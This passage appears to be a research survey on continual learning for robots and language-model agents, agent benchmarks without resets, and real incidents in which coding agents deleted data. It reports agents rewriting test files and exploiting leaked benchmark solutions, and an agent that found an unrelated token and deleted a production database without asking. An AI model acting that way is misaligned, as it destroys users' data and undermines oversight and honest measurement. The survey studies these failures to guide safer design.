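| Method | Mug | Wind | Hurdles | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, continuing from earlier training | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
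| SAC, starting from nothing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Classifier without weights | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues report that QWALE is 20% to 60% more successful than further training and unweighted classifiers. With only ten runs per method, some of these differences amount to one or two successes. QWALE also needed 20% to 40% fewer steps on average than the next-best method in the main comparison. In the wind task, SAC trained from scratch succeeded as often as QWALE but took about twice as long. Continuing from earlier training did far worse there, so earlier experience can hurt an agent that relies on it in the wrong way.

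Nothing in these environments can end the agent's life, despite the paper's title. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, and they modified the simulated runner so that it could get up after flipping over. QWALE does not test whether a state is a trap. Its preference for familiar states might keep an agent away from some new dangers, but it could also lead a search robot back along a corridor whose floor had since collapsed.

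### Simulating a fall before it happens

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) describes an agent that can predict a fall before it happens. At each step, the agent simulates many possible action sequences, scores each by its simulated reward plus a learned estimate of the reward that would follow, and forms a plan that favours the best ones. It takes the plan's first action, then plans again.

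Simulation takes a lot of computation, so the agent looks far ahead only when it is uncertain. It judges itself uncertain when several value networks disagree or when their recent predictions had large errors, which often follow a change in the world. Otherwise, it relies mainly on a learned policy trained on data from planning.

Lu and colleagues divide the loss from planning only H steps ahead into two parts:

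loss = loss within H steps + γᴴ · ( V⋆(s⋆) − V(s) )

Here s⋆ is the state an ideal planner would have reached after H steps, and V⋆(s⋆) is the reward it could earn from there. V(s) is the reward the agent will earn from the state it actually reaches. A fall can make the second part very large, because an agent on the ground earns little reward and struggles to learn more.

In one test, a one-legged hopper had to match a target speed that changed without warning. The adaptive planner averaged a reward of 0.48 per step over its lifetime, compared with −2.42 for TD3 and −13.1 for PPO. TD3 and PPO failed even though they also practised on simulated runs from the same model. A planner that always used the full amount of computing scored −0.30, because it had no learned estimate of what came after its planning horizon. The adaptive planner did about 12% as much planning. With a humanoid and a four-legged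 body, the full planner did slightly better than the adaptive one.

The agent could recognise a fall it had never experienced because Lu and colleagues gave it a perfect model of its current environment and updated the model whenever the environment changed. A robot in a real building would have to get its knowledge of falls from somewhere else. Even a perfect model is not enough if the danger lies beyond the planning horizon. In the harvest example, an agent that simulated nine days would avoid the collapse only if its estimate of the value of day 10 already accounted for the shrinking stock.

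### Staying safe when the world changes

An agent that learns throughout its life can also forget how to act safely. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods can adapt to changes without forgetting earlier skills or breaking safety limits. In two of their three environments, a running body loses and regains limbs and must stay under a speed limit. In the third, a robot arm closes a tap, presses a button and shuts a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee.

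They compared PPO, which ignores safety, with methods that limit safety costs and methods that try to prevent forgetting. One of the latter, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for changing parts of the network that mattered in earlier tasks:

penalty = Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ⋆)²

Here θᵢ is a network weight, θᵢ⋆ is its value after an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how important the weight was for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from every reward. Another version, CF-EWC, does not change the reward but gives less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

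The table gives results for the cheetah-like runner and the arm. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of what the agent had gained by learning it. A negative number means the agent did better when the task returned.

| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
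| PPO (plain) | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO (safe) | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID (safe) | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC (continual) | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC (both) | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC (both) | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

For the runner, Safe EWC reduced the safety cost by 95% and the reward by 22% compared with PPO. With the arm, it kept the safety cost low but succeeded only 14% of the time. Its low forgetting there shows little, because it had learned little that it could forget. CPO succeeded far more often with the arm, but its safety cost was nearly three times as high.

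Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget more, but this depends on the method. CPO forgot a lot, while CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO with the runner. In the test with the four-legged body, another safe method forgot the least. The arm's safety costs also varied so much between runs and tasks that small differences in the table mean little.

The arm trained with CPO tipped the mug more often when it switched from the tap task to the button task, although the rule about the mug was the same. Violations rose again when the arm returned to the button task. An agent may therefore break a safety rule it learned in one task just as another task begins.

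The designers give these agents a safety cost at every step, so the agents do not have to discover what is dangerous. The cost for the mug is its tilt in degrees, which rises before the mug falls over. But the agents only have to keep costs low on average, and the arm gets a new arrangement of objects every 500 steps. Coursey and colleagues leave open how to enforce a limit that an agent must never break, as in controlling a rocket engine. They suggest that this may require an agent that cannot forget safety-critical behaviour.

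## Language-model agents in sessions that are not reset

An assistant that runs on a large language model can do many tasks for a user without being reset. Unlike most of the robots described so far, it starts with a broadly useful policy, which it learned from huge numbers of restarted attempts. What it adds during use is mostly text, in the form of a longer conversation, notes and files.

### What changes while the agent works

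A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a harness. The model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harness carries out the commands in that text, such as opening a file or sending an email, and returns the results to the model.

Developers set the network's weights before release, partly through reinforcement learning with resets. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) observes that in many organisations, an agent is therefore no more capable on its last day of use than on its first.

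The conversation keeps growing, but the model can read only a limited amount of it at once, called the context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The agent may also save notes or write files, which can outlast the conversation.

Training before release does not count as learning in a single lifetime, because every attempt restarts. Whether an agent learns in this sense during use depends on what we include in the agent. If we include only the weights, it does not learn, because they do not change. If we also include its conversation, notes and files, it does, because earlier events can change how it acts. Behdin and colleagues accept this wider view in principle, but consider it an open question whether a limited context window is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which earlier action caused a later result.

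In a single lifetime, the consequences of an agent's actions must also persist. An agent that starts each task with an empty conversation and a clean copy of its files has been reset, even if its weights change between tasks.

### The same tasks with and without a fresh start

Most tests of language-model agents reset everything between tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) measured what changes without those resets. They had three models do the same tasks from two existing benchmarks twice, once in separate sessions and once in long sequences, and graded both runs the same way.

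The first benchmark, GAIA2, simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Froger and colleagues used 160 search tasks and 95 "execution" tasks, which require the agent to change something. They arranged these in 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. Everything carried over from one task to the next, including the state of the phone. They ordered the tasks so that doing one correctly never made a later one impossible, but the agent's errors remained. If it deleted the wrong contact, for example, that contact was missing from then on.

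The second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of programming problems from real software projects. The agent worked through up to 40 problems from the same project, and 420 problems in total. Its conversation and its own folder carried over between problems, but the harness restored the project's code to the right starting version before each one and told the agent so. A bug the agent introduced therefore could not affect the next problem, although a mistaken belief about the code could. Meinert and colleagues would not count this as one continuing lifetime, because the agent gets a reset and a signal that a new task has begun.

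The table gives the average success rate in separate sessions, followed by the rate in sequences.

| Model | GAIA2 search | GAIA2 execution | SWE-Bench Pro | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% | −5.9 |

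The models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed close to their earlier results, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse on all three sets of tasks. Its drop on the execution tasks is within the margin of error, but the other two drops are not. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro had scored almost the same on the execution tasks in separate sessions, so a test with resets would not have revealed the difference.

Models also became less consistent, which the average success rates do not show. Froger and colleagues ran each GAIA2 task five times and each programming problem three times. The share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, it fell from 44.5% to 36.9%, although the average success rate barely changed.

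An agent can become less consistent while its average success rate stays the same. Suppose a model solves one task in three runs out of three and another in one out of three. If it later solves each in two out of three, its average is still 67%, but the share of tasks it always solves has dropped from half to zero. One likely reason for such a drop is that a task starts from a different state in each run, because the effects of the agent's earlier actions in that run carry over.

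All three models also produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task than in separate sessions. On GAIA2, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models looked at 24% to 32% fewer files and started editing sooner, which is sensible if the agent already knows the code. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy, but DeepSeek v4 Pro, which cut its output the most, often made broad edits too early. It also changed the project's existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in separate sessions.

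### The script that stopped at 130 contacts

In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent had to go through the user's contacts, which the phone returns ten at a time. It wrote a script that fetched them in batches and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks. If the phone holds more than 130 contacts, the script misses the rest, and the agent may search an incomplete list without noticing.

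Other scripts avoided this problem by comparing the number of contacts fetched with the total the phone reported. In 1,574 runs, agents wrote scripts to fetch records in batches. Runs whose scripts had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked for completeness. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks or generally careless work may explain some of the difference.

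The agent could correct the script at any time, so the script is not a trap. The error persists because the script still returns plausible results, which gives the agent no obvious reason to check it. A reset between sessions would have deleted the script, removing the error but also losing the time savings.

Discoveries that designers do not want can persist in the same way. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake left the code's hidden history readable. Agents found the official solutions there during the early tasks, and by the third task they were solving everything. They never did this in separate sessions, where each reset erased what they had learned.

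### Why a larger context window did not help

The losses may occur because summaries leave out something important. If so, a larger context window should help, because the agent can keep more of the original conversation. Froger and colleagues tested this on SWE-Bench Pro by raising the context limit from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. Sessions then reached up to 900,000 tokens. The table shows how much success rates in sequences differed from those in separate sessions.

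| Model | 200,000-token window | 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −0.8 points | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 points | −4.3 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −6.1 points | −15.1 points |

All three models did worse with the larger window, so losing information to summaries can't be the main cause. A long unedited history seems to hurt performance on its own.

On GAIA2, a much smaller context window of 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and lowered success in separate sessions by 2 to 12 points. When tasks ran in sequence, two of the three models now produced more output than in separate sessions, because they had to work out again what the summaries had left out.

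Changing the window size therefore reduces one problem but creates another. Froger and colleagues could not determine how much of the loss came from old text, poor summaries, outdated beliefs or reduced effort, because these interact within the same session.

### Training inside a long session

Froger and colleagues concluded that agents need practice in sessions like these. Their method, sequential reinforcement learning or Seq-RL, works as follows:

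1. The model does one task after another until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens. It succeeds at only about a quarter of these tasks, so the history contains many real errors.
2. The researchers save the whole session, including the conversation, the files and the state of the simulated phone. Training never rewards or penalises anything in this frozen history.
3. The model continues from the saved point eight times. Each time, it does the same six further tasks without a reset between them.
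4. Training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely.

The reward for each of the first five tasks is

Rᵢ = 0.85 · rᵢ + 0.15 · (average of r over the later tasks)

where rᵢ is the score on task i, which depends mainly on whether the agent succeeded. The sixth task counts only its own score. Suppose an agent scores 1 on the first task but leaves behind a careless script, and then averages 0.4 on the other five. Its reward for the first task is 0.91. If a careful script would have raised the later average to 0.8, the reward would have been 0.97. Trouble that appears only in a seventh task has no effect, so the "incentivized" episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is six tasks long.

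The method trains the model to handle unbroken sessions, but the training still depends on resets, because the researchers restore each saved session eight times to compare what follows.

Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a Meta model, on 9,600 tasks similar to those in GAIA2. When the model did these tasks separately, its average score rose only from 0.537 to 0.555 during training. The same tasks were much harder after a long history, and its score on them rose from 0.232 to 0.443.

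The next table gives success rates on SWE-Bench Pro. None of the extra training included any programming.

| Extra training | Separate sessions | Sequences | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six-task sequences without a long history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL (long history and six-task sequences) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

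Seq-RL reduced the gap to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for training on single tasks. On GAIA2, the gap fell below 1 point. In sequences of programming problems, the model trained with Seq-RL spent 2.7 turns per problem on testing, while the original model spent about 1.1 and often submitted no changes late in a sequence.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the long history. Training on single tasks after such a history did almost as well as the full method, scoring 6.3 points lower. The six-task sequences mainly reduced the agent's output, by 21% to 41% compared with this single-task variant.

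There is even weaker evidence that rewarding later outcomes helps. Without that part of the reward, success on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 42.0% to 39.1%, a drop within the margin of error. Froger and colleagues have tested the method on only one model.

### Whether experience makes agents better

The tasks in these sequences do not build on one another, so an agent does well as long as its history does not hurt its performance. Other benchmarks test whether an agent improves with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks in six fields, each with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working on the task.

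In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It may make up to 15 queries per question and earns more for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer and fewer queries. Halfway through, some tables and columns change, so the agent has to discard part of what it learned.

Asawa and colleagues run each system with its history and again without it on the same problems. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history provides:

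gain = (R_history − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

If a system averages 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. Dividing by the room for improvement keeps a system that was already strong from appearing to learn faster or slower than it did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, a gain of 25.4%, using its full conversation and no special memory. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain conversation, at $18.40 per run. With ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run.

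Asawa and colleagues conclude that a plain conversation beats systems designed to manage memory. This is a little too broad, because one such system, Mem0, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4 at the same cost as the plain conversation.

Agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They also relied too much on the most recent problems. In the task on disease studies, even the top-ranked system learned almost nothing. These sequences contain only tens of problems. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

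Keeping notes can still help an agent. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every kind of memory gave better results than no memory. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

Results also depend on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series in which parts of earlier solutions were deliberately made useful later. In the ordinary series, good and bad memory designs performed almost alike, and memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made performance worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which links 100 subtasks in each of five fields, found that doing them in sequence usually helped, though how much varied widely by model and field.

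Memory can do harm when an agent retrieves a correct lesson for the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that saved skills while repairing several families of software bugs. The experimenters kept the skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill that worked for one family improved or lowered overall performance.

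### Updating the weights during use

An agent can also change its weights while people are using it. GRPO does not suit this, because it compares several attempts at the same task, and a live agent usually gets only one. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) instead stores each attempt in a replay buffer and uses it for several updates. The updates change a small set of added weights, which the system loads into the running model.

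In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the conversation | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
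| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The last three methods update the weights. SDPO did best, partly because it learns from written feedback as well as a score. The first column of results is the fairest test of learning, because the final figure includes scenarios the model had trained on. With REINFORCE++, reusing old attempts from the buffer for up to 25 updates improved performance, but training became unstable at 50.

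These results are compatible with the good results of plain conversation in Continual Learning Bench. Asawa and colleagues tested much stronger models, none of which updated its weights, while Fallah and colleagues tested one small model on one kind of task, with an automatic check of every answer.

An agent that learns from one attempt also never finds out whether another approach would have worked better. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving a copy of the user's files before each task. The agent does the task once and receives one piece of feedback. Later, when the computer is idle, it tries the task seven more times in separate copies of the files. The original model scores these attempts using criteria it drew up from the user's feedback, and the agent learns from the comparison.

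The extra attempts are useful only if the scores are accurate enough. Suppose a single attempt would earn 0.5 on average and the best of seven would earn 0.7. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the attempt with the highest score beats relying on a single one if

(average best of seven) − (average single attempt) > 2ε

where ε is the largest error in any score, apart from an error common to all of them. In this example, the scores have to be accurate to within 0.1.

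With a small Gemma model, the method raised average scores during use by 10.7 points on research tasks and 4.5 points on office tasks, compared with a model that did not learn. Learning from the single live attempt raised research scores by 5.6 points and lowered office scores by 0.4. EvoSkill, which has the agent write down skills without changing its weights, lowered both. However, another program simulated the user, and feedback from real users may be less informative.

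Like Seq-RL, this method lets the agent practice with resets again. It works for a folder of files, which is easy to copy, but it can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different email.

### Safety tests and agents that keep changing

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward signal and its task is too complex for it to find the best policy. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop learning. Most agents work in a world that changes, partly because of their own actions, and for users whose goals also change. Cursor Tab, which suggests code, learned from programmers' reactions to make 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

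The main objection is that safety test results apply only to the version tested. Developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, but a system that updates as often as Cursor Tab goes through 12 to 16 versions a day. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, an introduction to a series of essays, raises the question of which of today's safety techniques will stop working as agents become better at learning while in use.

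Learning can also undo safe behaviour, as it did with Coursey and colleagues' robot arm, which tipped the mug more often when its task changed. Tan and colleagues found that their agent kept its general abilities, but none of their seven tests measured safety.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes or needs people to retrain it. This is a good argument for repeated testing, but it does not show that a changing agent is safe between tests. To manage that risk, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also point to Lyft, which alternated between its old and new matching systems in real use before adopting the new one everywhere.

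This kind of monitoring detects harm after it has begun. That is acceptable when a driver ends up in the wrong district, but it is too late when the first mistake cannot be undone.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, recommends a compromise in which the agent collects experience during use but its developers update the model offline. They release the new version only if it passes tests of its new and old skills and its compliance with safety limits. The agent therefore adapts more slowly than it would if it were updated during use.

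Even this would not cover an agent whose notes and files keep changing between releases. The three models that Froger and colleagues tested had fixed weights, yet DeepSeek v4 Pro rewrote test files about ten times as often in long sessions, and agents exploited the hidden solutions only when their discoveries carried over. A safety test that begins with an empty conversation could miss both behaviors. Developers could save a range of long sessions, as Seq-RL does for training, and start tests of each new version from them.

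## Irreversible mistakes by deployed agents

An agent can rewrite a flawed script from an earlier task, but it may not be able to restore a database it has deleted. In 2026, several users reported that coding agents had destroyed data the users depended on. In the two best-documented cases, the users got their data back because a hosting company had kept a copy or could restore one.

### A startup's database

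PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent, made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing.
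2. It ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. Without asking, it sent one delete command. The volume held the production data and its backups, and within nine seconds both were gone.

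The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their reservations. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data that Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed this, and that it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that the company kept disaster backups at another site. The delete command had made these backups look unavailable. The deletion was therefore not a trap, but Crane could not have known this for more than 30 hours.

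Several simple measures could have prevented the loss. Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A token that worked only in the staging environment would also have protected the production data. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but the setup process did not make the choice obvious. The tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, but Crane also wants limits on what it can do, so that a token for managing web addresses can't delete anything.

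The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action whatever the real cause. But if it is right, a rule against deleting production data would not have helped, since the agent did not expect to delete any. Crane concludes that the hosting service has to enforce limits on destructive commands, because an agent can ignore written instructions.

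### Two websites, a television series and 48,000 files

Earlier in the year, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, when an AI agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole computer setup. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was moving a second website to the same cloud service. Claude had advised against having the two sites share one setup, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev did not want the trouble and cost of keeping them apart.

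Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the software could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. The command destroyed two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. He recovered the database with help from Amazon support. Separate setups, or a person checking the planned deletions, would probably have prevented the loss.

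An AI agent's reported deletion of a Swedish television series is much less certain. In October, unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted a fully edited season of *The Challenge*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

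The agent is only alleged to have deleted the edited season, and the broadcaster denies it. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit regardless of who deleted it.

A third claim, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, has even less support. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes it to a developer who made it in September, but the source is a Reddit post that is no longer online.

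### What incident reports cannot show

These cases show that agents can cause such losses, but not how often they do, because nobody publishes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten deletions would be alarming in 10,000 tasks but very few in 10 billion.

Reports also tend to give the more dramatic version of events. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, although the article includes TV4's finding that the cause was human. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), describes Grigorev's records as lost, although he got them back. Another, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss".

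Other incidents attract almost no attention. In the Railway forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's own agent to look into a connection error. The agent allegedly deleted the database and a disk holding about 400 MB of backups. Nobody replied, and the user later marked the case as solved. A collection of news stories could therefore exaggerate individual losses and still miss most incidents.

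### Who learns from the mistake

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a list of the rules it had broken, but writing the list did not change the model's weights. Later runs will not have the lesson unless someone gives it to them.

Crane could add a warning to his project's instructions, but only agents working on that project would read it, and they might not follow it. Railway's 48-hour delay protects every customer from mistakes by any agent or person. The model's developer could also train later versions on similar situations, which might improve their behaviour on services without such a delay.

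Because many copies of an agent share one model, the developer can learn from losses that each user suffers only once. For the developer, each user is like a new episode that starts with intact data. Suppose each session has a one in a million chance of destroying a user's data, and people run 10 million sessions a day. A user who runs ten sessions a day would take about 270 years on average to lose data, but the developer would have about ten cases a day to study.

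Comparing this kind of learning to learning from episodes can hide the harm it does. The copies share the same weakness, so if a correction takes two weeks, another 140 customers lose their data in the meantime. Customers also bear most of the damage, so a developer that pays little for their losses may accept too many of them, just as the simulated humanoid kept falling when each fall carried only a small penalty. And if a single mistake harms everyone, no customers are left to benefit from what the developer learns.

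Driverless car companies rely on a more organised version of this arrangement. Crashes can kill people, so a company can't let each car learn by crashing. Its engineers can instead simulate a dangerous situation, such as one car's near miss, let the software fail there as often as necessary, and send the corrected version to the whole fleet. The company can also stop the fleet from doing something it does not yet do safely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, paused its freeway rides more than once in 2026.

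Coding agents are harder to correct in this way than Waymo's cars because responsibility for them is divided. Waymo controls both its cars' software and where they operate. The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's agent, Railway's hosting service and a token the customer had stored, and each company could fix only its own part. A simulation also has to contain the relevant danger to be useful, and a test system for coding agents might not include an old token in an unrelated file.

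### Sorting actions before taking them

Engineers can also prevent some first mistakes by sorting actions according to whether anyone can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent can delete a file it has just created.
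- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no affordable remedy.

The name of the first class can be misleading because, in computing, an action is usually called idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that condition but is not harmless. Zhai and colleagues exclude such actions by also requiring that the action leave the world unchanged.

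Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add a class for mistakes that are hard but not impossible to repair, and attach a rule to each class:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Viewing proposed changes to code | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | Creating a database table whose removal leaves a small trace | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
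| R3, hard to recover | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without permission |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the old state exists, the user can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The deletion of PocketOS's data fails the second condition because only Railway could restore the data, so it fits R3 best, even though PocketOS got everything back. The same deletion through Railway's website would have been restorable for 48 hours, so an action's class depends on how the agent carries it out as well as on what it does.

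Agents can mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one, or the reverse. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's data and told him that he could not restore it, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses a list written in advance instead of the agent's judgement, and it treats any action not on the list as irreversible. Unlike a learned reset policy, it can therefore block a dangerous action that nobody has tried yet, as long as the list is correct.

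The list is hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or be able to undo it.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs from one model, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have required it for 18. The improvement came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule.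 The recordings can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions or approved them out of habit.

### Rolling back the agent and rolling back the world

A developer can remove the latest part of an agent's conversation and continue from an earlier point, but this does not undo what the agent did outside the conversation. If an agent emails the wrong customer and the developer removes that step from its context, the customer still has the email. The agent no longer has a record of sending it, so it might send it again.

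Zhai and colleagues use this distinction to decide how an agent should respond when the user changes an instruction partway through a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and cuts the context back to just before it. It then undoes or compensates for later actions where it can, and makes a new plan. In 1,008 simulated runs, the method did about as well as starting again and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

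They also summarise each task by the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If three of four tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. They claim that at least a quarter of the agent's actions should then cause unavoidable losses if they need to be changed. But this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that spends nearly all its time reading files would take far fewer such actions than one that mostly sends emails.

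Restoring the world to an earlier state can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file, and then a colleague changed another paragraph. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A method that compared the three versions of the file could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged. Resets in most experiments avoid this problem because no one else has done work that needs to be preserved.

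### Testing recovery separately from task skill

An agent can be good at a task and still make things worse when something goes wrong. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, an outside service completed the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. For example, an agent renewing a subscription might charge a customer 1,200, receive an error message and charge the customer again.

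Sah and colleagues counted recovery only in pairs where the agent had completed the task without the fault:

recovery rate = (pairs where both runs succeeded) / (pairs where the normal run succeeded)

Two small Llama models completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5%. Each normal run was paired with a run that included a fault. The recovery rate counts only pairs in which the normal run succeeded, so that a lack of basic skill isn't mistaken for a failure to recover. The models succeeded despite the fault in 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, a recovery rate of 46.7%. When the system simply retried failed requests, it repeated an action that had already taken effect in 53% of all trials.

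The newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs but recovered in only 21% of cases with simple retries. GLM-5.2 completed 78% and recovered in 22%.

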